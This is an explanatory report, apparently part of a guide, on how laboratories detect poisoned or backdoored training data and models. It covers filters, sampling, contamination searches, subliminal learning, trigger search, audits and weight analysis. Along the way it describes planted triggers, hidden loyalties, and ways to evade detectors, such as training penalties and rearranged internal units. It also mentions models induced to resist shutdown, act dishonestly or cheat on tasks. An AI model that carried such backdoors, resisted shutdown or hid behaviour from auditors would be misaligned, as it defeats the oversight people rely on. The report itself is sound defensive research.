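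The laboratory inspects a copy and leaves the original in write-once storage. A program checks that every file opens, that every record has the fields the vendor promised, and that no item is far longer or shorter than the rest. It also checks for invisible characters and letters from unexpected alphabets, since text that looks normal on screen can contain a trigger.

Next, the program looks for duplicates. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near copies, the program cuts each item into short overlapping runs of words and counts how many runs two items share. Removing duplicates would delete 199 of 200 copies of one poisoned recipe, but it would leave 200 different recipes that share only the phrase "on a copper Tuesday". The laboratory should record the duplicates before deleting them, because they may be evidence of fake accounts. If eleven writers have submitted nearly identical recipes,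 for example, they may be one person with eleven accounts.

The laboratory then compares the batch with the vendor's earlier ones, looking at the length, topics and vocabulary of the items and how many each writer supplied. Most changes have an innocent cause, such as new instructions to writers, and the vendor should be able to explain them. But if a dishonest freelancer has worked there for two years, the earlier batches may contain the same poisoned data, and the comparison may show no change. The laboratory therefore also needs a reference set from another source, such as 5,000 cooking questions that its own staff answered. For synthetic data, it can give the same prompts to a model it trusts and compare the answers.

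### Reading a random sample

People should then read some of the items. If $k$ of the $N$ items in a lot are poisoned and a reviewer draws $n$ at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned item is about

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}$$

If 250 of 50,000 items are poisoned, each random draw has a 0.5% chance of hitting one, and a reviewer needs about 600 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the same 250 items are among 200 million, the reviewer needs about 2.4 million draws. At ten seconds each, that is more than three years of work for one person. In general, for $k$ poisoned items among $N$, a 95% chance takes $n \approx 3N/k$ draws. This formula slightly overstates the work when the sample is a large part of the dataset, because it allows for drawing the same item twice.

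A reviewer can miss a poisoned item that is in the sample. If a reviewer recognises only one poisoned item in five, the sample has to be five times larger, or about 3,000 items in the smaller case. The cinnamon recipes are even harder to detect, because each looks fine alone and the reviewer has to see the phrase at least twice to suspect anything. A sample of 600 has an 80% chance of containing two or more poisoned items, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 950. The two recipes might also be hundreds of items apart, so a program should list the unusual phrases that recur in the sample.

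Reviewers should know the dataset's subject, because a security engineer may spot a flaw in a code example that a general reader would miss. But even experts find it hard to predict what a model will learn from a dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 small datasets of about 150 examples each. Fine-tuning on any of these datasets gave a model some behaviour with no obvious connection to the text, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Participants chose from a list of eight behaviours, and in 63% of trials they picked one that the dataset caused. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets caused several behaviours.

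A frontier language model identified the intended behaviour in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance. Its score rises to 86% if any behaviour the dataset caused counts as correct, but this overstates its ability. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause.

This study was small, with only 21 people's answers counted, and many of the side effects were modest. But a real reviewer has no list of eight answers to choose from. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from a commercial laboratory in which a dataset for teaching business skills looked ordinary but made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. A laboratory should ask both its reviewers and a strong model to write down what each lot of data might teach, and keep the predictions to test later.

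### How automated filters work

The simplest filter compares how often words appear in the lot and in a reference set of about the same size. For each word $w$, it computes

$$R(w)=\frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the lot}}{\max(1,\ \text{count of } w \text{ in the reference set})}$$

and flags items that contain words with a high ratio. Suppose the cooking lot mentions cinnamon 1,200 times and the reference set 1,000 times. The ratio is 1.2, which nobody would notice. "Copper" might appear 250 times in the lot and 50 times in the reference set, mostly in connection with pans, for a ratio of 5. Counting pairs of words works much better here, because "copper Tuesday" appears 200 times in the lot and never in the reference set, so its ratio is 200.

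Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency filter on a dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned item with no false alarms. On another poisoned dataset, about Israeli dishes, it caught nothing because no word stood out enough.

A language-model judge reads each item with instructions to look for signs of tampering. It can respond to meaning as well as individual words. A judge given a description of the attack caught all the poisoned items about Israeli dishes. A judge without a description first read 1,000 items, listed suspicious themes, and then flagged items that matched them. This version caught every BadMagick item, but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag about 3,100 harmless pairs in the cooking lot.

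Other filters use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Activation clustering sorts the items into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. An isolation forest splits the items at random again and again, and flags those that end up alone after only a few splits. Spectral signatures, a third method, gives each item a score:

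$$s_i=\big((x_i-\bar{x})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the item's embedding, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the embeddings, and $v$ is the direction in which the items differ most. The filter removes the items with the highest scores.

All three methods work best when there is enough poison to stand out as a group. *GradSentry* (2026) notes that filters that compare items with each other depend on the amount of data and perform worse when clean items greatly outnumber poisoned ones. With ten poisoned pairs among 40,000, the direction in which the items differ most will probably reflect an ordinary difference in subject, such as desserts versus soups, and not the poisoning.

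Poisoned data can also look ordinary. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against items that seem statistically normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned crowdsourced contributions. Most configurations caught none of them, and the best missed the majority, with an F1 score of 0.378. (F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.) The judge checked criteria such as safety and confidentiality, but the poisoned examples contained nothing harmful.

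### What a 99.9% filter achieves

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much a very good filter would hinder an attacker. They start from the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, which they take to contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much for the same amount to get through:

$$\frac{287{,}000}{1-0.999}=287\text{ million tokens}$$

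If a filter catches 99% of poisoned tokens, an attacker still needs to plant only 29 million to compromise a model. In the paper's example, a model trains on 100 trillion tokens, of which 287 million would be 0.00029%. The paper concludes that even extremely accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model.

This is a little too gloomy. The attacker now has to place about 250,000 documents instead of 250, and the laboratory would flag around 249,750 of them, which somebody ought to notice.

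The bigger problem is that the calculation gives each poisoned document an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, whereas real misses tend to come in groups. Suppose a laboratory tests its filter on 1,000 poisoned documents, each using a different technique, and the filter misses one. Its catch rate is 99.9%. An attacker who uses the missed technique for all 250 documents gets them all through, and needs 287,000 tokens, the same as with no filter. Someone with a copy of the filter, or of a similar public one, can search for a technique it misses.

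Similarity between poisoned documents can also help the laboratory find them. If 250 poisoned documents share an odd phrase and the filter catches three of them, the laboratory can find the other 247 by searching for that phrase.

When a laboratory combines filters, the share of poisoned items that gets past all of them depends on whether the filters tend to miss the same items. Two filters that miss 1% and 10% of poisoned items will together miss 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 1% if every poisoned item that gets past the first also gets past the second.

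Banerjee and Aarne also assume no false positives, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 200,000 harmless documents among 200 million. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents and the filter caught nearly all of them, only about one in 800 flagged documents would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take more than 3,300 hours.

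Discarding everything the filter flags takes much less work. Banerjee and Aarne warn that false positives would make the model less capable, but losing 0.1% of the documents should do little harm unless most of the mistakes are in one kind of text, such as security research or Uyghur news. The laboratory should therefore count the flagged documents by topic and language before deleting them. At the same rate, the filter flags only 40 harmless pairs in the cooking lot, which a person can read in less than an hour.

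### Testing the filters with known bad items

The laboratory needs to measure its filters' catch rate on data like its own. Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary testing, which means planting known malicious samples that the filters should catch. They propose it to detect tampering with the filters, but it can also measure the catch rate.

To support a claim that the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned items, the laboratory needs to plant about 3,000 of them, as with the harmless markers, and the filter has to catch them all. Even then, the result is weak evidence about other kinds of poison. The test should therefore include nonsense triggers, fluent triggers such as "on a copper Tuesday", insecure code and one-sided opinions, with a separate catch rate for each. An overall average would hide a low catch rate for one kind, which an attacker could exploit.

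People who didn't build the filters should write most of the test items. A second group should study the filters and try to beat them, since a determined attacker would do the same. The laboratory puts the items into a copy of the lot so that none can reach the model by mistake. It also runs the filters on clean data to measure false positives. It should repeat the test whenever a filter changes, and sometimes without warning.

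Banerjee and Aarne also want laboratories to keep the filters' workings secret and to have separate teams build different stages, so that no insider understands every stage. They admit that this slows people down and could make the filters worse.

### Searching for leaked test questions

Benchmark contamination is easier to look for than a backdoor because the laboratory has a copy of the benchmark questions. The usual method is to search for overlapping text. *K2-Horizon* scanned all its training data with a tool that takes every run of eight consecutive tokens in each benchmark question and looks for it in the training documents. The tool gives rare runs more weight and requires a closer match for short questions than for long ones. The default run length is five tokens, but *K2-Horizon* used eight to require a longer overlap. It then removed the documents that matched any of the 18 benchmarks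 it reported results on.

Such searches often find very little, but contamination should be measured by the share of a benchmark that leaked, not the share of training documents that contain benchmark text. *FLUX* (2026) describes a scan of about 62 million documents that found 243 with text from nine benchmarks, or about four in a million. Those 243 documents contained 517 benchmark items, 322 of them from MMLU, an exam with about 14,000 test questions. If those 322 are all different test questions, roughly 2% of the exam had leaked.

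Some matches are harmless. In *SRPO* (2026), an eight-token search flagged three of the 500 questions in a mathematics benchmark because they contained stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Leaving out those questions lowered the model's score from 81.2 to 81.0. Reporting both scores is good practice because it shows readers how much the overlap might matter.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper about a model that screens prompts for attacks, describes a project that searched its training data for overlap with test sets and removed first too much, then too little. An early rule compared runs of just four characters and removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training data. After the developers replaced that rule, 21.3% of the prompts in one test set still overlapped with the training data, even though the search had included that test set. At least 176 of its 1,964 prompts remained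 in the training data word for word. After removing the matches from a first search, a laboratory should run a second search with a different rule.

Overlap searches also miss paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a collection of machine-translated training text, warns that translated questions can evade the search and still inflate scores. The laboratory can translate its most important benchmarks and search for the translations too. For paraphrases, it can use embeddings to find the training items closest in meaning to each question and have a person check them.

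Some benchmarks include a unique marker string in their files. Finding the string in a dataset is strong evidence that someone copied the benchmark, but its absence is only weak evidence that no one did, because someone could have copied the questions without the string.

### Asking whether a model has seen a text

The model that wrote a synthetic dataset may have memorised a benchmark and may repeat the benchmark's answers in new words. The buyer usually can't search that model's training data, but a membership test can estimate from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text.

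Planted phrases make it easier to test whether a model was trained on a particular text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.902 for such a test. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. After a simulated opponent paraphrased all the text, only 31% of the planted phrases survived, but the AUC was still 0.864. Even without paraphrasing, the detection rate was only 55.7%, so a negative result would not rule out that a model was trained on the text.

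Most existing benchmarks contain no such phrases, so the auditor has to rely on how well the model predicts the text. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, split each document into chunks and score how strongly the model's predictions suggest that it has seen them. They combine the scores so that a few well-memorised passages can count heavily. They then compare the document with $n$ others that the model definitely didn't train on. If $m$ of those score at least as high, the document's p-value is

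$$p=\frac{1+m}{n+1}$$

If none of 99 comparison documents scores as high as the tested document, $p$ is 0.01. An auditor who tests hundreds of documents will get some low $p$-values by chance. Niu and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the cut-off so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the flagged documents (here 10%) are false positives.

The table gives the share of documents that the test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

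| Documents | How the model trained on them | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 15.6% |
| Synthetic web-style text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% |

The test is much better at judging a whole collection than at identifying individual documents. With 100 scientific papers, half of which were in the training data, it detected a difference from unused papers every time, but it identified fewer than 10% of the papers the model had trained on. A result for the whole collection may be enough for a benchmark, because the buyer mainly wants to know whether the model was trained on it.

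The error rates hold only if the comparison documents closely resemble the suspected ones. When Niu and colleagues used comparison records with too many long answers, the share of mistakes on one list rose above the 10% limit. For a benchmark, the best comparison is a set of unpublished questions that the same people wrote at the same time. Questions about more recent events could be harder for the model to predict, which would make the older ones look memorised. The auditor also needs the model's probability for each token, which a commercial provider may not supply.

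### Subliminal learning

A model can pick up a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it, so searching the text for poison may find nothing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises the best-known example, by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The number lists that taught a model to speak German to Michael work similarly.

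Some of the signal may lie in how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number. The new lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so frequencies are not the whole explanation. They do help explain why reading the data is so ineffective, since a preference for the number 417 might be visible across 10,000 lists without making any single list look odd.

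Early experiments suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same parameters, and Banerjee and Aarne still treat this as a requirement. They advise special care with text written by the model that the laboratory is training. This precaution is sensible but no longer sufficient, because Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs.

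The effect was much weaker when the teacher and student were different models. When they were the same model, 97% of students were more likely than any control to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in probability among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When one was Pythia and the other OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Researchers also disagree about when subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning through adapters. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole cause.

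The hidden trait can be more serious than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor and of a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, although small changes to the set-up could remove the effect. Checking what the text means does not protect against transfer either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

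Attempts to remove the signal have had mixed results. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, estimated how strongly each training item had pushed a model towards preferring an animal. For one model's preference for dogs, the highest-ranked 30% of items were enough to produce the full effect. For another model, the ranking was nearly useless for every animal except dogs. The method also requires the laboratory to know which preference it is looking for. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing a teacher model's written reasoning did not consistently both stop the transfer and let the student learn the intended task.

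### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on inspection. In *Phantom Transfer*, they hid this kind of influence in ordinary-looking training data, using a public set of about 52,000 instructions with short, sensible answers. Models trained on the poisoned versions came to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the version. The attack worked even when one company's model wrote the answers and another company's model trained on them.

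The filters that had caught BadMagick did little better here than picking items at random. Word-frequency filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned items, and a judge given the target and the attack method flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%. The filters flagged similar shares of clean data.

The attack survived 11 defences in all, counting a control that removed a random 10% of the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

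| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

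Each percentage comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean nothing. But some reductions are large. Paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%, although Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin. The attack therefore "survived" in the sense that no defence stopped all four versions, though some clearly weakened it. A laboratory still couldn't depend on any of these defences, because it wouldn't know which version it faced and wouldn't have examples of the poison to train a classifier on.

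The experiments covered only fine-tuning with short answers, and the planted behaviour was a favourable opinion rather than something like insecure code, so the results may not hold more widely. In most tests, every item came from the poisoned source. The strength of the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned data, so a vendor that supplied 1% of a fine-tuning mix would probably have much less influence. A version with a trigger also survived the judge and paraphrasing, but half of its data was poisoned. The experiments did not formally test human reviewers, although the experts' poor results on the surprising datasets give little reason to expect that people would do better.

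The attack was also unpredictable. When the researchers tried it on three more models, the preference for Reagan appeared in 96% of one model's answers but only 6% of another's.

Later work found a trace that these filters had missed. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, examined each dataset as a whole instead of judging its items one at a time. They took the embedding $\phi$ of each answer $a_i$, subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer $r_i$ to the same prompt, and averaged the differences:

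$$\Phi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\phi(a_i)-\phi(r_i)\big)$$

Differences unrelated to the hidden preference tend to cancel out, while a slight but consistent leaning adds up. For a dataset with a hidden preference for Catholicism, the 20 words or phrases closest to the result included "spirituality" and "compassion".

When the clean answers came from the same model that had written the poisoned ones, a term related to the hidden preference appeared in the list for 97% of the datasets. The method also wrongly flagged 7% of the preferences that a dataset didn't have. When the clean answers had to come from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often reveals only a general subject, such as religion, and can't tell whether the preference is for or against it. Jürß and Liò also tested only fully poisoned datasets with one hidden preference each, so the signal might disappear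 in a partly poisoned lot. Still, the method costs little to run, and a laboratory could use it to check every synthetic lot before mixing it with other data.

The same result gives the laboratory another reason to insist on knowing exactly which model wrote the data. With that record, it can generate the clean answers that make the comparison work best. It can also question the model under the vendor's saved instructions. A model instructed to love cinnamon, for example, will probably name it when asked for its favourite spice. But if the vendor has hidden the real instructions, the laboratory may learn of the preference for cinnamon only from the behaviour of a model trained on that lot of data.

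## Testing a model trained on the data

A batch of training data written by a model with a hidden preference, such as a love of cinnamon, may read like a batch from a model without it, but training on the two should produce different models. A laboratory can check a batch by training small models with and without it and comparing their answers. This works quite well for changes that affect ordinary conversation, but badly for backdoors with an unknown trigger.

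### How to run the trial

The laboratory trains two groups of models from the same starting point, with the same settings and the same clean data. One group also gets the 40,000 cooking pairs. The control group gets the same 40,000 questions, with answers from a model the laboratory trusts. If the control group had no cooking data, the comparison would mostly show that training on recipes makes a model talk about food.

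In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts (trigger included) with normal answers. Two of their results looked like successful detections when they compared the backdoored models only with the original model, but the controls showed that neither was.

The trial should use the whole lot, even though everything else is smaller than in the real run. If a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents, a 1% sample of a lot with 250 of them would contain only two or three, and the trial would probably find nothing. The clean data matters too, since Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer Michael in German only after they added ordinary number lists.

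Each finished model then answers a fixed set of questions. These should cover its favourite things, requests it ought to refuse, small programs to write, and whatever the reviewers predicted the lot might teach. The laboratory repeats the training with several random seeds, because chance alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose it trains four models with the lot and four controls, and every model trained on the lot names cinnamon as its favourite spice more often than any control does. If the lot had no effect, the probability of that result would be

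$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{4}}=\frac{1}{70}\approx 1.4\%$$

With three models in each group, the false-alarm rate would be 5%. A laboratory that compares 200 behaviours with four models in each group should expect about three false alarms, so it should repeat any suspicious comparison with new seeds before accusing a vendor.

The compute needed for a test depends mainly on the size of the model. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If the cooking pairs average 300 tokens and make up a tenth of the training mixture, one run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about three and a half hours on a single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Eight runs take a little more than a day. Testing pre-training data takes more compute because it requires training a model from scratch. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens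 takes about 83 chip-hours, and training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes about 14,000.

### Why a small model can mislead

Testing with a smaller model costs less, but the model may be too small to learn the behaviour. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, for example, worked far less often in their smallest model than in their largest. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same 30 poisoned datasets, each favouring a different public figure. The larger models learned more of these preferences.

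The pattern is less regular in the backdoored models that Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released with *ToxScreen* in July 2026. They fine-tuned about 800 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, each to show one of four behaviours when a trigger was present. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model size.

| Aim of the backdoor | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
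|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label harmful requests as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answer in a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Speak badly of one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

A trial on the 4-billion-parameter model alone would have made the first backdoor look weak and the third look alarming, but neither impression would have held for all the larger models. The six models come from four families, so they differ in more than size, and a laboratory should run trials on at least two families. For fine-tuning data, it can also train an adapter on a copy of the model it plans to use, which removes most of the uncertainty about whether results from a different model apply.

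Standard benchmarks didn't reveal Hu and colleagues' backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors shifted scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoored models' TruthfulQA scores differed from those of matched clean models by up to 10%, while scores on the other three benchmarks generally stayed within about 2.5%. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and backdoors that changed the model's tone or its opinion of one person raised it. Without a matched clean model for comparison, a laboratory couldn't tell that the score had changed.

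### Looking for an unknown trigger

*ToxScreen* mainly tests whether someone can find a trigger without being told what it is. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has been poisoned. Some triggers are simple, such as the word "pls" or the phrase "the year is 2027". Others can be worded in many ways, such as any reference to Joe Biden or a request in Gen-Z slang. The trigger for the backdoor that attacks Elon Musk is any conversation about him. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most cases, and 1% or 5% in the rest.

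The most effective method was crude. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

They conclude that this look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. That holds only if "effective" means that the trigger has more effect than ordinary words. In one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In a 7-billion-parameter classifier, the trigger ranked 23rd. Such sensitivity to random words is still a bad sign, and the laboratory should find the cause before using the model.

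The bigger limitation is that Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. Their test shows that a tester can recognise the trigger when they try it, which is easier than finding it. The difference is modest for a one-token trigger, because a tester could try every token in the vocabulary. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 151,665 tokens, about six times as many as Hughes and colleagues tried. But "copper Tuesday" is at least two tokens long, and there are about 23 billion ordered pairs of tokens in that vocabulary.

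Gradient-based search, which uses the model's internals to improve a string step by step, never found the trigger. It found jailbreaks instead, because many odd strings make a model comply with a harmful request and nothing in the search favors the one the attacker chose.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured $\sigma_1$, which describes how much a small change in the input alters the connection between the model's parameters and a behaviour such as refusing. They compared its value with and without each candidate $c$:

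$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

A real trigger tends to bypass the model's refusal mechanism, so $\rho$ falls. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.70 but reports results with 0.80, so a laboratory should set its own cut-off using models it has deliberately poisoned.

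A laboratory testing a data lot has an advantage over the *ToxScreen* tester because it has the data. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, it is in the lot. The laboratory can list every phrase that appears in at least ten questions, add each one to test prompts, and compare the trial models' answers with those of the controls. "Copper Tuesday" would be on that list, and adding it to prompts would make the trial models recommend cinnamon. The laboratory also does not need to guess the attacker's aim, since any large difference is worth investigating. This method would miss a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a style of writing.

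All the *ToxScreen* backdoors came from fine-tuning, usually with a far higher proportion of poisoned examples than an attacker could get into a web crawl. The look-up might work just as well on a backdoor from pre-training, but these results don't establish that.

### Automated audits

An auditor can also question a model to look for signs of poisoning. Petri, a widely used tool, has an AI agent hold long conversations with the model while another AI scores the transcripts. Draganov and colleagues tried it on models they had poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan, and the scores barely differed from those for a clean model. Asking direct questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" worked better. An AI judge concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of a clean one.

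The results were worse when the poison had a trigger. With blunt questions, the judge flagged the backdoored Gemma model as suspicious 80% of the time, but the other three backdoored models 0% to 20% of the time. It never identified a backdoor from those answers, or mentioned the trigger (Reagan) or the planted preference (Catholicism). The clean model, which it flagged 10% of the time, was also a Gemma, so only the Gemma result has a fair comparison. In that case, the audit did detect that something was wrong.

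Auditors do especially badly when they don't know whom the hidden behaviour benefits. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extremists whose plans would help a particular politician. The models behaved normally with everyone else. Five simple auditing techniques detected nothing, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Each technique's result comes from 30 answers, so its true success rate could be almost 10%. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. It succeeded at most 3% of the time on models whose training data was 3% to 12.5% poisoned.

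When the auditor was told everything, Petri drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models, but also in 70% of those with an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. An auditor without that baseline might have reported a backdoor in a model that had none.

Audits look more promising in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), though the task was easier in some ways. The researchers openly trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia, and most of these behaviours had no secret trigger. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which had the audited model continue many varied pieces of raw text. An attempt succeeded if any one of ten guesses was correct. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for the hardest models to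 audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

One of their tools, which has the model write the *user's* next message instead of its own, would suit a trial run particularly well. One model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When it wrote users' messages, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the bias in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. A model trained on the cooking lot might similarly invent users who mention copper Tuesdays.

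### Reading the weights

Testers can also look for a backdoor in the model's weights. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several years of work on this. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) concludes that weight analysis works best on small models with clean reference models for comparison, and much less well on large, complex ones. Methods that search for the trigger arguably did best in the programme's contests. The report describes the problem as unsolved for large language models.

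A trial run happens to produce the clean reference models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses about five of them to find a trigger without running the suspect model. The method scores each token by how strongly the fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. The raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated clean models give very similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in the clean models:

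$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method scored "ledger" highest among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but the models were very small, with about 360 million parameters.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. The best one translates the changes in the weights into ranked lists of words, and it put a word that named the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it among lists of unrelated words.

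Both papers also show how to defeat their own detectors. When Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the detector found neither of two triggers, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. Petrowitsch and colleagues used two evasion techniques, and no single detection method withstood both. Rearranging the model's internal units hid backdoors from weight-based methods, and penalising leaks on ordinary prompts hid them from methods based on activations or outputs.

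These attacks matter less to someone buying data, because they require control of the training program or the finished weights. A freelancer who writes recipes can't add a penalty to the laboratory's training objective. Weight-based methods are therefore more promising for testing data lots than for testing models downloaded from strangers, at least when the data is used for fine-tuning. If the poison arrived in pre-training, the laboratory may have no clean earlier version of the model for comparison.

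Microsoft's scanner does not need a clean version of the model. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then looks for recurring strings and checks whether each one captures the model's attention or makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner was less reliable for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies.

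The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they made themselves. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. For a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive Harry Potter fans, the difference on triggered prompts was about 204 standard deviations above normal.

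Prompts that were only related to a trigger also stood out, by about 3.7 standard deviations, so a tester doesn't need to guess the exact trigger. However, the 518 groups of test prompts included a few that Haselhorst and colleagues had chosen because they were close to triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for a popular subject like Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger as unusual as "a copper Tuesday".

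Other interpretability tools are better at recognising a trigger in use than at finding one beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple classifier, using a model's internal activity, separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUC above 0.99. The classifier had not been trained on the trigger, but it could detect it only once somebody entered a triggered prompt. Recognising a trigger also doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but some of those features did not control the triggered behaviour.

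### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

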